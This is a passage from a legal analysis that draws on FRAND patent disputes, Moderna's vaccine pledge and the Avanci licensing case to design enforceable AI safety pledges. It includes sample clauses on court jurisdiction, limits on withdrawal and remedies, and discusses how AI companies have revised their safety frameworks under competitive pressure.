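English courts can also influence cases abroad by declaring that a willing patent holder would grant an *interim licence*, which covers the implementer until the court sets the final terms. The implementer pays a provisional sum that the parties adjust later. A patent holder that refuses risks a declaration that it has broken its FRAND promise. If it agrees, it can no longer get the implementer's products banned in other countries, because a licensed company does not infringe.

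German judges saw this as interference. In September 2025 a Munich court barred Amazon from asking a London court for an interim licence to InterDigital's patents, the first order of its kind, according to RPX's *German Court and UPC Issue First-Ever Anti-Interim-License Injunctions in SEP Dispute*. The Mannheim division of the Unified Patent Court, which most EU countries share, soon issued a similar order. The division considered the interim licence equivalent to an anti-suit injunction, as Mondaq's *InterDigital v Amazon* explains. In October the English judge, Meade, responded by forbidding InterDigital to obstruct the rest of the London case.

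In February 2026 the Mannheim judges decided that Amazon had broken their order, although InterDigital, which had obtained the order, said Amazon had not. They required Amazon to tell the English court that it was limiting its claim, and threatened fines that could reach tens of millions of euros. The two companies had nearly agreed on how to end the fight over jurisdiction, but the Mannheim judges objected to their settlement. Meade (2026), the English judge in *Amazon.Com, Inc & Ors v Interdigital VC Holdings, Inc & Ors*, gave way "with very considerable reservations" because one court had to stop. It was his seventh hearing devoted entirely or largely to the jurisdiction fight.

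English courts still use interim licences. WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (November 2026) reports more of them in cases that Warner Bros. Discovery and Paramount brought against Nokia.

Four courts ruled in a dispute between Samsung and ZTE in May 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Continued FRAND Divergence* (2026).

| Court | What it did | Payment from Samsung to ZTE |
|---|---|---|
| High Court, London | Declared the terms of a worldwide licence | $392 million for five years |
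| Chongqing court | Accepted ZTE's offer as FRAND | $731 million for six years |
| Munich court | Banned infringing Samsung products in Germany, and said what worldwide terms it would have set | $640 million for five years |
| Unified Patent Court, Mannheim | Proposed a settlement that neither side had to accept | $640 million to the end of 2028, or $730 million to the end of 2029 |

Part of the gap came from how the courts treated a licence that ZTE had granted Apple in 2020. The London judge used it as his main comparison, with adjustments. WilmerHale reports that the Munich judges rejected it as a comparison without having it in evidence.

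Samsung had the lowest figure from the London court, but ZTE had not agreed to be bound by it and had an injunction that could keep Samsung's products out of Germany. Cleary Gottlieb concludes that the injunction gave ZTE real commercial leverage, while Samsung had only a declaration.

### Power without a local patent

Most of these courts got their power from local patents. A court can ban infringing products in its own country, so a company may accept worldwide terms to keep selling there. This applies even if the company has promised nothing, because a patent binds everyone in the country that granted it.

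An AI safety pledge is not backed by any such property right. Robart's order against Motorola is a closer precedent, because it rested on a contract and on his jurisdiction over the company. A court can have jurisdiction over a company that made a pledge if the company is based there, has assets or users there, or consents.

If a pledge has no clause choosing a court, the company's *seat* is the strongest basis for jurisdiction. American courts can hear almost any claim against a company in the state where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. European courts also have broad power over companies based in their countries. In *BSH v Electrolux*, the EU's highest court held that a court in the defendant's home country could hear claims that the defendant had infringed Turkish and British patents.

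A company's assets in a country mainly help with enforcement, because a court can seize a bank balance or a data centre to collect a fine. German courts can also hear some claims against foreign companies because they own property in Germany, but only if there is a further connection with the country.

If an AI company has users in a country, that country's courts can usually hear claims connected with the service those users receive. That would help a German hospital whose contract repeats the pledge. It would be much less useful to a non-profit that wants to stop a worldwide release, because its complaint has little to do with German subscriptions.

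Having users in England may not be enough to bring a foreign AI company before an English court. A claimant suing a foreign company there normally has to show a real prospect of success, bring the claim within one of a list of permitted grounds, and persuade the judge that England is clearly the appropriate place. In Acer and ASUS's case against Nokia, Arnold held that the claims met the second requirement because they concerned Nokia's British patents, which are property in the country. A claim to enforce a safety pledge would need another ground.

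A company's consent can give a court jurisdiction. If the company agrees in its pledge that a named court may hear claims against it, enforcers don't have to spend the days before a release arguing about where its customers live.

### Which court could act in time

Suppose a company called Marlow, based in San Francisco, has trained a model in Canada and sells access to it in Germany. On Monday, an employee warns one of the named non-profits that Marlow will publish the model's weights on Friday without a Confirmation. If Marlow publishes them, someone in Brazil will have a copy within an hour.

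A California court is the best choice. It has jurisdiction over Marlow without any special clause, and its judges can issue a temporary order within a day or two. The managers who would approve the upload live nearby and could face punishment if they ignored the order. The judge would only have to check that Marlow has made a binding promise and has no Confirmation.

A German court might find that it has power over Marlow, but only after the two sides had argued the point. It could order Marlow to stop selling access in Germany and fine Marlow if it disobeyed. To stop the upload in San Francisco, the non-profit would probably need an American court to enforce the German order, and American courts rarely enforce temporary orders from abroad.

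Training the model in the Canadian data centre did not break the pledge, which restricts only the model's release. A Canadian court could be useful if the only copy of the weights were in that data centre, but Marlow probably has other copies.

A Brazilian court would act too late. The person who copied the weights has signed nothing, so the pledge gives the non-profit no claim against them. Even if another law allowed a judge to order one copy deleted, thousands of copies might exist by then.

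The outcome would be different if Marlow kept the weights secret and only let customers use the model on its own servers. A court order the following week could still make Marlow switch off access, and even a German order would prevent some of the harm. With published weights, the enforcers need a warning before release. A company that means to break the pledge may not give the notice that clause 6 requires, so in Marlow's case the enforcers depended on the employee to warn them.

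### One court, arbitration or several courts

An *exclusive court clause* requires every claim to be brought in one court. If that court is where the company has its headquarters, its orders take effect where the company makes its decisions, without needing recognition by a foreign court. But if the court is slow, or its judges are reluctant to restrain a large local employer, the enforcers can't bring their claims anywhere else.

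In the United States, the drafter should name a state court. A company can consent to a court's power over it, but its consent can't authorize a federal court to hear a type of case that federal law doesn't let that court hear.

*Arbitration* works better across borders once there is a final decision, because more than 170 countries have joined a 1958 treaty on enforcing arbitration awards. In the Acer case, Nokia offered implementers an immediate licence. Three arbitrators, none from either side's home country, would set the final terms and publish a summary of their main reasons. In May 2026 the Court of Appeal held that this offer satisfied Nokia's promise to license.

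WilmerHale's *English Court of Appeal Approves Choice of Arbitration as Global (F)RAND Venue* (2026) calls the decision controversial because it effectively forces implementers to arbitrate against their will. An AI company that signs an arbitration clause in advance would not have that complaint. The decision also may not last, because Nokia relied on the idea that a patent holder may choose the most favourable of several reasonable terms, and the UK Supreme Court has since rejected a similar rule about royalties in Optis v. Apple.

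But arbitration is a poor way to stop a release that is only days away. The International Chamber of Commerce, whose rules Nokia proposed, can appoint an emergency arbitrator, but its 2021 rules allow that person 15 days to decide. Only those who signed the arbitration agreement can use this procedure, so the named non-profits would have to sign it too. Arbitrators also can't punish a company for ignoring them, so the enforcers might still need a court.

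*Several parallel forums* would let the enforcers try another court if the first refused to help, and make it harder for a company to delay the case in one court. But in the patent cases, Samsung and ZTE got incompatible answers, and Amazon and InterDigital spent months arguing about which court could decide what. A small non-profit could not afford such a fight. Wolters Kluwer's *A Mode of Performance, Not a Discharge* argues that it is up to the standards bodies to remedy forum shopping, which they could do by amending their policies or arranging for arbitration. A new body for AI pledges can do either when it drafts its rules, before anyone signs.

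The sample pledge works best with one home court and a narrow exception for emergencies elsewhere. Every pledge should also use the same law, so that the same words mean the same thing for every company. California law is a reasonable choice because several leading companies are based there, and its Civil Code lets outsiders enforce a contract made expressly for their benefit. English law has a clearer statute on the subject, but a judge in San Francisco might need expert evidence to apply it, which takes time. A judge in Paris would have the same difficulty with California law, which is a drawback of using one law for everyone.

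### The court clause

> 8. (a) California law governs this Pledge, whichever court hears the case.
>
> (b) The Home Court is the court named in the Schedule for the place where the Company has its headquarters. The Company accepts that court's power over it in any claim by the Body or by anyone entitled to enforce this Pledge. All claims must go to the Home Court, except under paragraph (c).
>
> (c) To prevent a Release that would breach this Pledge, a claimant may also seek a temporary order from a court in any place where the Company, a business it controls or a copy of the model is located. The claimant must start a claim in the Home Court within three days, and must ask the other court to cancel its order if the Home Court decides that the Release may go ahead.
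>
> (d) The Company will keep an agent near the Home Court to receive court papers, and will accept them by email at any hour.
>
> (e) The Company and the businesses it controls will not ask any other court to prevent or delay a claim that this clause allows.
>
> (f) If the Company moves its headquarters, the Home Court stays the same unless the Body agrees in writing.

In paragraph (b), the company gives the kind of consent that is in dispute in the WTO case. The consent covers claims by the named non-profits because the company might otherwise argue that it had consented only to claims by the Body. Technical questions still go to the panel under clause 7, and in an emergency the court's job is to block the model's release until the panel has answered them.

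Paragraph (c) would let a non-profit go to a London court if a British subsidiary were about to publish the weights. The London judge would still have to be satisfied that English law allowed the claim, but the company could not object that it had never agreed to appear there. Requiring a claim in the Home Court within three days reduces the risk that both courts will decide the whole dispute.

Under paragraph (e), a company that asked a foreign court for an anti-suit injunction would break its pledge. The Home Court could order it to withdraw the request, much as Robart restrained Motorola. The paragraph does not bind foreign judges, who may object to an arrangement even when both parties accept it, as the Mannheim judges did.

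No clause in the pledge binds companies that have not signed it. If a developer that has not signed publishes an equally dangerous model, the enforcers have no contract to sue on, even if the developer is based in the Home Court's jurisdiction. Action against that developer would require a different legal claim or legislation that imposes the duty on all developers.

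## Preventing a company from withdrawing when the pledge becomes costly

A company that has signed the sample pledge may later want to escape it, most likely when a confirmation is late and a rival has just released something better. Patent holders have tried to escape their promises in three ways. Some sold the patent to a firm that had promised nothing, one announced that its promise was over, and others licensed their patents through an agent that had made no promise.

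### A $1,000 promise and its later owners

In 1994 National Semiconductor wanted IEEE to use its NWay technology in Ethernet, the standard for wired office networks. NWay lets devices from different makers detect each other and choose the best way to communicate. In June, National wrote to the chair of the IEEE working group and promised that, if IEEE based its standard on NWay, it would license the technology to makers and sellers of compatible products for a one-time fee of $1,000 each (FTC 2008). Because it stated a price, this promise was much more precise than a typical FRAND commitment.

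IEEE adopted the technology, and the patents later went to a spin-off called Vertical Networks. In 2002 Vertical sent IEEE new terms, which it said replaced all earlier assurances. A year later it transferred two of the patents to N-Data, a company that only collected patent royalties, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2008). N-Data knew about the 1994 letter, IT World Canada reports, but it refused to license for $1,000 and demanded far more. An FTC official estimated the cost to the industry at roughly $20 million a year over 13 years (Route Fifty, *FTC, N-Data settle unfair trade case*, 2008), or about $260 million in total.

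The letter had offered a licence "to any requesting party", and N-Data argued that it had acted in good faith because nobody had contacted National. That is a weak excuse, since a manufacturer has little reason to pay $1,000 before anyone asks for it.

The FTC accused N-Data of unfair competition, and N-Data settled in January 2008. Two of the five commissioners dissented, including the chairman. *Dissenting Statement of Chairman Majoras* (2008) argues that the facts did not support antitrust liability and calls it "insupportable" to use consumer protection law for the benefit of large companies. She had a point, because those companies could have asked National for signed licences in 1994.

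The FTC's final order also covers N-Data's successors and anyone it assigns its rights to, so another sale would not have restarted the dispute. But the order came 14 years after the promise and six years after Vertical disowned it. Because N-Data settled, no court decided whether the promise bound a buyer who had never signed it.

ETSI later addressed the problem in clause 6.1bis of its policy, which treats a FRAND undertaking as a burden on the patent that binds later owners. Wolters Kluwer points out that such a burden may not work the same way in every legal system, so the clause also requires sellers to preserve the undertaking in the transfer documents. Each undertaking also covers companies under common ownership with the one that signed it. Hamblen and Kitchin (2026) give an example in *Tesla, Inc and another v InterDigital Patent Holdings, Inc and others*, where one InterDigital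 company signed the undertakings and another owned the patents, but the undertakings still covered them.

How a sale affects an AI company's pledge depends on what is sold. If a buyer acquires the company's shares, the company keeps its contracts. In a merger, the surviving company normally takes them over. But under American law, someone who buys only selected assets, such as a model's weights, usually doesn't take on the seller's obligations without agreeing to. A company could therefore use an asset sale much as Vertical did, transferring the assets to a buyer that had made no pledge.

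### When Moderna's pledge ended

On 8 October 2020 the vaccine maker Moderna announced that "while the pandemic continues", it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against others making vaccines to fight the pandemic. On 7 March 2022 it issued an "update" saying that it would never enforce the patents against vaccines made solely for 92 low- and middle-income countries, but that it expected other companies to respect its rights elsewhere. That August it began suing Pfizer and BioNTech, although the World Health Organization did not declare the emergency over until 5 May 2023.

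In the English case, the parties proposed three end dates for the pledge. Moderna's earliest was July 2021, when Britain had more vaccine than it needed, and its fallback was the date of the update. Pfizer and BioNTech argued for May 2023. Richards (2024), in *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc*, rejected July 2021 because a pandemic is a worldwide event and can't end one country at a time. But he also found that readers could not work out from the pledge exactly when the pandemic would be over, which a manufacturer selling vaccines every day would have needed to know.

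The judge chose March 2022 because he held that Moderna had been free to change its mind. The pledge ended with a standard paragraph that American companies use to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits when a forecast turns out wrong. That paragraph listed Moderna's position on enforcing its patents among the "forward-looking statements", which it described as "neither promises nor guarantees".

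Pfizer and BioNTech also argued that they had a contract with Moderna under Massachusetts law because they had accepted its offer by making vaccines. Richards found no offer, acceptance or consideration. The two companies had agreed to supply Britain with 30 million doses before the pledge existed, and they conceded that they had not relied on it.

The pledge still had some legal effect. Richards held that a patent holder who says it won't enforce a patent consents to its use. Pfizer and BioNTech therefore had a defence for the 17 months between the pledge and the update. But the consent was not contractual, so Moderna could withdraw it without notice.

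In *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*, Contreras (2024) expresses concern about the loss of the remaining 14 months. He argues that the standard paragraph almost certainly played no part in Moderna's thinking, and that other courts should ignore it. He warns that industries that depend on patent pledges will suffer if companies can retract them at will. He is probably right about the paragraph's purpose, but it may have mattered less to the result than he suggests, because Richards also found that Pfizer and BioNTech had neither accepted an offer nor given anything in return.

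The Malaysian newspaper The Sun reported that an appeal over one of the patents failed in August 2025, which left Moderna entitled to damages for sales after March 2022.

An AI company can "update" a safety framework on its website in the same way. As AI companies sell shares to the public, their announcements will also probably include the paragraph about forward-looking statements more often. Richards did mention one practical use for such a pledge. Manufacturers could infer from it that Moderna would probably agree to a binding contract if they asked. A hospital or government that wants to rely on an AI company's framework could also ask for a binding contract, and it would learn something from a refusal.

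### Licensing through someone who has promised nothing

Tesla sued InterDigital and the licensing agent Avanci over the price of a 5G licence. Avanci owns no patents and has made no promise to ETSI. It offers carmakers one licence to all the patents on its platform and cannot license any single owner's patents separately. Some owners had cited its earlier 4G licence as proof that they were keeping their own promises to ETSI. Yet Avanci maintained that its 5G terms, though fair in its view, did not have to be FRAND. If that was right, owners could use the joint licence to satisfy their promises to ETSI, but nobody could enforce the terms of those promises against Avanci.

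In 2025 the Court of Appeal ruled two to one against Tesla. In a passage quoted by ip fray, Lord Justice Phillips wrote that the patent owners "have not somehow extended the scope of their undertaking to ETSI" by joining Avanci's licensing platform. Each owner had promised only to license its own patents. Tesla could ask each owner for a fair licence or pay Avanci's price for the joint licence, but a court could not set a fair price for the joint licence.

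Lord Justice Arnold dissented. He thought the case could usefully settle whether Avanci was right to call its licence FRAND, and whether the patent owners could rely on the licence to fulfil their own promises.

The Supreme Court unanimously sided with Tesla in July 2026. Tesla had argued only that joining the platform did not release the patent owners from their promises. Hamblen and Kitchin explain that the lower court's majority had instead answered the claim that joining enlarged those promises, which Tesla was not making. The Supreme Court found nothing in ETSI's wording that ends a promise when several owners appoint an agent. It also thought the danger of hold-up was, if anything, greater when owners who together control over 90% of the relevant patents make a joint offer.

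Avanci's success made it hard for the company to argue that carmakers could simply negotiate with each patent owner instead. Its lawyer told the court that the platform connected 89 patent owners with 86 vehicle brands and replaced more than 7,500 separate licences, and he called the alternative a "licensing debacle".

The court decided only that Tesla had a real prospect of success. It did not find Avanci's price too high, and it rejected Tesla's broader argument that every licence offer must be on FRAND terms. Wolters Kluwer expects Tesla's main difficulty at trial to be fairness to the many patent owners who are not part of the case. But it draws from the decision the useful rule that an owner who delegates its licensing is still bound by the standard its licences have to meet.

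An AI company could try something similar by supplying its model to a joint venture it half owns. Clause 1 of the sample pledge covers only businesses the company controls, and a 50% share may not give it control. The joint venture could then offer the model to the public, and the company would say it had released nothing.

### Anthropic's revision

AI companies have mostly not needed such manoeuvres, because they can rewrite their own frameworks. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and finds that voluntary commitments have the weakest institutional design. They are also the arrangement that governs the most capable models in practice.

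In February 2026 Anthropic revised the 2024 policy in which it had committed to hold back dangerous models that lacked adequate safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and many of the stronger safeguards are now recommendations for the industry. It adds regular public reports on risk and a roadmap of safety goals, but these goals are targets, not firm commitments. The policy still provides for delaying a model, roughly when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its rivals and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant.

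Thomas quotes Anthropic as explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Thomas says that Anthropic "abandoned" its guarantee, but he blames the market more than the company because he thinks competition left it "no choice". A developer that spends longer on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors it needs to pay for the next model. He adds that OpenAI responded to the same pressure by spending less time testing models before release.

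That goes too far, since Anthropic already knew in 2024 that it had competitors. A promise to hold back a dangerous model is tested only when holding back is expensive, usually because a rival has not held back. A promise that lapses then protects people mainly when they need it least. On the other hand, Anthropic made the change openly and gave its reasons, when it could have kept the old wording and interpreted it loosely.

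### Clauses that depend on a competitor

Several frameworks allow a company to relax its safeguards because of what a competitor does:

- *Anthropic's 2024 policy* applied its exception for less careful rivals, mentioned earlier, even to one that was only about to pass a threshold. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.
- *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* of 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm that the risks really have changed, to announce the adjustment and to check that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.
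- *Google DeepMind's framework*, as revised in 2025, notes that Google's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.
- *Meta's 2025 framework* has no explicit clause of this kind, but its highest risk level applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Once a competitor has released a model with the same ability, Meta's own model may no longer be unique.

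OpenAI's clause has the most useful conditions, and Meta's is the easiest to overlook because it is part of a definition. Each company judges for itself whether its exception applies. Two companies could each cite the other's weaker safeguards and lower their own, one step at a time, without either breaking its framework.

### An exercise in reading exceptions

OpenAI's patent pledge is easy to study because its exceptions fit in one sentence. OpenAI promises to use its patents only "defensively", as long as the other party does not threaten or bring a claim against OpenAI, start a proceeding, help anyone else do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

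OpenAI would be the first to decide whether an exception to its patent pledge applies, because it chooses whether to sue. The words "a claim" are not limited to patents, so a newspaper that sues OpenAI over copyright may lose the pledge's protection. A "proceeding" might include a complaint to a regulator. An expert witness who gives evidence for someone else's lawsuit could count as helping with it. MBHB's *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024), a law firm's commentary, argues that the words about harm could cover any competitor, or even a critic.

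A court might read "harm" more narrowly, since the words before it all concern legal disputes. MBHB also argues that a statement on a website would give an accused company no defence. The Moderna ruling, three months earlier, suggests that it could, at least in England and until OpenAI withdraws the pledge. But the firm is right that OpenAI can rewrite the page at any time, and that the promise may not bind a buyer of the patents. *OpenAI's patent pledge* (Lenarczyk and Aboy, 2025) examines the pledge in light of the Moderna ruling and adds that it has no clear duration, which makes it harder for others to rely on. OpenAI was giving up little in any case. It had 11 American patents when MBHB looked, while Microsoft had obtained more than 1,800 in 2023 alone.

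The same exception would ruin a safety pledge. If a company promised to hold back unsafe models "so long as no one engages in activities that harm us", a rival's successful product launch could release it from the promise.

### When a company should be able to change its pledge

Some changes to a pledge are reasonable. A required test may measure the wrong thing, a required safeguard may block only harmless requests, or researchers may find a better safeguard that the pledge does not mention. If a company could never change its pledge, it would have to keep spending money on measures that nobody believed in anymore, which would discourage other companies from signing.

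The argument about competitors should also be taken seriously. If a dangerous ability is already freely available, one more model with that ability may add little risk. A company that stops may lose the income it uses for safety research, and its customers may move to a less careful developer. In Han and colleagues' mathematical model, described earlier, the most successful strategy was to work safely only with others who had made the same commitment.

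But a second unsafe model usually adds some danger. It may be cheaper or easier to use, and it may remain available after the first developer has fixed its own model. A competitor's conduct therefore justifies weaker safeguards only if someone has compared the two models and found that the second adds little danger.

An outsider can judge whether a revision is justified or opportunistic by its timing, the evidence for it, and who agreed to it. A change announced months before any model depends on it is more credible than one announced with a model's release, as OpenAI's clarification was in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. New test results, unlike the loss of a customer, are a reason to change a threshold. A company with a sound reason should also be able to persuade someone who does not share its profits to agree to the change.

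### Ways to limit withdrawal

The drafter has five main devices, none of which is enough alone.

| Device | What it prevents | How a company could still escape | Cost to an honest company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Sudden withdrawal by press release | Let the pledge expire just before a costly release | Low if the term is short |
| Notice period | Withdrawal in the week of a release | Give notice early, as a precaution | Low |
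| Outside consent to weakening | Quiet edits and private deals | Put pressure on those who must consent | May delay a sensible change |
| No withdrawal for models already trained | Withdrawal to sell a finished model | Train a new model after the pledge ends | High if a safeguard proves impossible |
| Duties on successors and affiliates | Escape by sale or reorganisation | Sell to a buyer who ignores the duty | May lower the sale price |

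A fixed term is better than a promise with no end date, because American courts often allow a party to end an indefinite contract by giving reasonable notice. It is also better than a term tied to a vague event, such as the end of the pandemic. The notice period for withdrawal should reflect how fast companies release models. Avanci's patent owners can leave its platform on six months' notice, but a frontier company may finish and release a model in less time.

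Under the rule on trained models, the pledge still covers a model that was trained before the company withdrew. This rule does the most to remove the temptation to withdraw, because a company is most likely to want to withdraw when it has already paid for a model that can't pass its tests. If withdrawing never releases that model from the pledge, the company has little reason to withdraw in a hurry. But the rule can be harsh when a required safeguard turns out to be impossible, so the company needs a way to change the safeguard with outside consent.

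In American law, the two parties to a contract can usually take away a beneficiary's rights without its consent until the beneficiary relies on the promise, sues on it or accepts it at either party's request. A company could therefore persuade the body to cancel the pledge before the named non-profits had done any of these things. Under section 311 of the Restatement, the parties lose this power if the promise rules out such changes, so the pledge should expressly prohibit them without the non-profits' consent.

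### The withdrawal clause

> 9. (a) This Pledge lasts three years and then renews for three years at a time. The Company can end it only at the end of a term, by giving the Body and everyone described in clause 5 at least 12 months' written notice.
>
> (b) After this Pledge ends, it still applies to every model whose training began before it ended, and to every model built from one of them.
>
> (c) Any change that weakens this Pledge or cancels it early, including a higher threshold or an easier test under clause 3A, takes effect only if most of the Body's independent directors and most of the organisations in the Schedule consent in writing. The Company or the Body must send them the proposal and the evidence for it 60 days in advance.
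>
> (d) If another developer has released a model that scores at least as high on the Biology Test with weaker safeguards, the Company may ask the Technical Panel for permission to use weaker safeguards on a named model. The Panel may give permission for up to six months if it finds that the Release would add no significant risk. The Panel will publish its reasons. Permission never allows anyone outside the Company to copy the weights.
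>
> (e) The Company will not transfer a Covered Model, or the business that develops it, to anyone who has not first signed a pledge in this form covering that model. If a partner, agent or joint venture lets others use a model that the Company supplied, that counts as a Release by the Company.
>
> (f) No other statement by the Company, including any warning about forward-looking statements, limits this Pledge.

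Clause 5 should give the named organisations the right to enforce clause 9 as well.

Suppose Marlow, the company in the earlier example, has a finished model that its evaluator won't confirm. It first tries Moderna's method and publishes an "update" to its pledge. The update has no effect under paragraphs (a) and (f). Even if Marlow had given notice a year earlier and the pledge's term ended tomorrow, paragraph (b) would still cover the finished model. Marlow could train a new model from scratch after the pledge ended, but that would take a great deal of time and money.

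Marlow next agrees to sell the weights to a company that has signed nothing. Handing them over would break paragraph (e). It would also break clause 3, because giving an outsider a copy is a Release. If the enforcers hear of the sale in time, they can ask the Home Court to stop it. After the sale, they can still sue Marlow, but the buyer is in much the same position as N-Data. Bankruptcy is a bigger weakness. An American bankruptcy court can let a failed company abandon its contracts and may approve a sale of its assets free of many earlier claims. The body should therefore be ready to appear in such a case and ask the judge to make the safeguards a condition of the sale.

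Marlow might instead form a joint venture with a cloud provider. The second sentence of paragraph (e) counts the venture's launch as Marlow's own Release, whether or not Marlow controls the venture. Patent owners similarly keep their duties when they license through Avanci, but Marlow's enforcers would not need a court to infer this duty because paragraph (e) states it.

Finally, Marlow points to a rival that has released an equally capable model without safeguards. Paragraph (d) entitles Marlow to a fair hearing on this point before the Technical Panel. The Panel may agree if the rival's model is freely available and Marlow's would add little, but it may refuse if Marlow's model is much easier to use. Because this exception can permit a release but not forbid one, it should not add much to the risk under competition law.

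Paragraph (c) also closes a gap in the earlier draft. Under clause 3A alone, a company could have lobbied the body to raise the threshold from 36% to 50% instead of withdrawing. The body can still tighten the test by itself, but it now needs the non-profits' consent to loosen it. If the non-profits refuse every request, companies will give notice at the first opportunity, so the Schedule should name organisations that are willing to read the evidence and sometimes agree.

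## What a successful claimant can obtain

Clause 9 stops Marlow from withdrawing from its pledge, but Marlow may still break it and accept the consequences, which the draft does not yet specify. The patent cases are less helpful here than on earlier questions, because a FRAND commitment gets much of its force from the patent holder's need for a court order, and an AI company needs no such order.

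### When courts refuse to stop an infringer

Northway, the patent holder in the earlier example, can threaten Calder only because a court might order Calder to stop selling phones. If the court refuses, Northway can still claim a royalty, but it loses most of its power to demand an excessive one.

American courts used to grant these orders almost automatically. That ended in 2006 with *eBay v. MercExchange*. A jury had found that eBay infringed a patent on an electronic marketplace. The trial judge refused an injunction, largely because MercExchange was willing to license its patents, and the appeals court reversed him under a general rule that infringers must stop. The Supreme Court, in the opinion reproduced by WIPO, rejected both approaches. A patent holder that wants a permanent injunction has to show that:

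1. it has suffered an injury that cannot be repaired;
2. money would not compensate it adequately;
3. the balance of hardship between the two sides justifies an order;
4. the order would not harm the public interest.

Four justices added that some firms use the threat of an injunction "as a bargaining tool to charge exorbitant fees". They thought damages might well be enough when the invention is a small part of a product.

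A FRAND commitment makes the first two points hard to prove, because the patent holder has already agreed to accept money from anyone. In *Apple v. Motorola* (2014), the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, declined to rule out injunctions altogether. According to Essential Patent Blog's *Federal Circuit rules no per se prohibition of injunctions* (2014), the court said an injunction may be justified when an infringer refuses a FRAND royalty or unreasonably delays negotiations. But it upheld the decision to deny Motorola an injunction.

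European courts grant injunctions more readily. A paper summarised in *Fusco and Sterzi on Patent Injunctions in Europe* (Comparative Patent Remedies, 2026) calls them "near-automatic" at the Unified Patent Court. Competition law is the main limit on them in Europe.

### The steps in Huawei v. ZTE

In 2009 Huawei told ETSI that one of its patents was essential to the 4G standard and promised to license it on FRAND terms. ZTE used the technology in Germany without paying. In 2011, after talks failed, Huawei asked a court in Düsseldorf for an injunction.

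The German judges had two conflicting standards to choose from. Under a German ruling of 2009, ZTE needed to have made an unconditional offer and to have behaved as if it already had a licence. The European Commission seemed to think that willingness to negotiate was enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Huawei Technologies Co. Ltd v ZTE Corp. and ZTE Deutschland GmbH* (2015) took a middle course and set out what each side must do:

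1. The patent holder tells the implementer which patent it is infringing and how.
2. The implementer says that it is willing to take a FRAND licence.
3. The patent holder makes a specific written offer, including the royalty and how it calculated it.
4. The implementer responds promptly and in good faith. If it rejects the offer, it makes a specific FRAND counter-offer in writing.
5. If the patent holder rejects the counter-offer, an implementer already using the patent provides security, such as a bank guarantee, that covers its past use.

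If a dominant patent holder seeks an injunction without first taking the steps required of it, it may be abusing its position, and the court can refuse the injunction. An implementer that stalls loses this defence. The rules don't restrict claims for damages, because those claims don't keep products off the market.

English courts use FRAND injunctions, which end if the implementer takes a FRAND licence, as the Court of Appeal explained in *Optis Cellular Technology LLC & Ors v Apple Retail UK Ltd* (The National Archives). Managing IP's *Court of Appeal upholds landmark Apple v Optis ruling* reports that an implementer can face this kind of injunction if it will not agree in advance to pay whatever the court decides.

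### What Motorola's breach cost it

In September 2013 the jury also awarded Microsoft $14.52 million. Of this, $11.49 million was for quickly moving its European distribution centre for Windows and Xbox products from Germany to the Netherlands to escape the German sales ban that Motorola was seeking. The other $3.03 million was for the cost of defending itself against Motorola's injunction claims.

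The judge had told the jurors that seeking an injunction did not automatically break a FRAND promise, and that they had to decide whether Motorola had acted in good faith. The Ninth Circuit's 2015 opinion describes evidence that it had not. Motorola gave Microsoft 20 days to accept its offers and sued as soon as the deadline passed. A reasonable royalty would also have fully compensated Motorola without an injunction.

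Motorola argued that the First Amendment protected its right to go to court. The Ninth Circuit answered that a company can give up that right by contract, since otherwise no settlement of a lawsuit would be enforceable. An AI company might similarly argue that model weights are a form of speech and that a court can't forbid it to publish them. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests that the company's promise not to publish would be a good answer to that argument, though courts would scrutinize an order more closely if it were made before publication.

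### The complaint about delay

Patent owners object, as Motorola did against Apple, that limiting injunctions rewards *hold-out* (using a patent while putting off payment). If no court will order an infringer to stop, the worst it can expect from a lawsuit is to pay what it should have paid years earlier.

Judge Sharon Prost rejected this in a partial dissent, which WIPO reproduces. Litigation is expensive, she wrote, and a judge can increase the damages if the infringer negotiated in bad faith. A company is also entitled to challenge a patent before paying for it. She would allow injunctions only where the patent holder cannot collect its money, for example because the infringer has none or defies an order to pay.

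Recent English judgments give each side some support. In Optis v. Apple, the UK Supreme Court found most of Apple's existing licences unreliable as comparisons because they reflected a hold-out strategy, according to Comparative Patent Remedies' *The U.K. Supreme Court’s Decision in Optis v. Apple* (2026). The court also applied the six-year limit to past royalties, which may let an implementer avoid some of them by delaying long enough. But WilmerHale reports that in Samsung's dispute with ZTE, the judge thought threats of injunctions had probably helped push up the royalties in three of Samsung's other licences. Melamed and Shapiro, in *How Antitrust Law Can Make FRAND Commitments More Effective*, consider this kind of hold-up a very real danger, while their opponents worry more about discouraging inventors.

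Requiring the implementer to provide security, by setting money aside while the case continues, is a sensible compromise. The implementer gains much less from delay, and the patent holder still cannot shut it down. The Delhi High Court recently reaffirmed in two cases that it can require such security. Security is useful for AI pledges too, with the AI company providing the money.

### An AI company does not need a court

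Marlow doesn't need a court's help to publish its weights, so a judge can't stop the release by refusing a request from Marlow. The enforcers must sue instead. They can seek an order against the release, damages for any loss they can prove, or a sum that Marlow agreed to in advance.

Claimants enforcing a safety pledge should find the American test for injunctions easier to meet than a FRAND patent holder does. The patent holder has already agreed to license its patent for a fee, whereas money cannot undo the copying of a model's weights. California courts ask similar questions before making a temporary order, chiefly whether the claimant is likely to win and which side would suffer more. Marlow will reply that the non-profit suing it has suffered no harm. A statement in the pledge that Marlow agrees money would be inadequate helps the claimant, though a judge need not accept it.

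Security can be a bigger obstacle, because a California court that grants a preliminary injunction normally requires the claimant to guarantee payment of the defendant's losses if the order later proves wrong. If a delay costs Marlow $100 million a week, no non-profit could afford to give that guarantee. Marlow can waive this protection, and the pledge should require it to.

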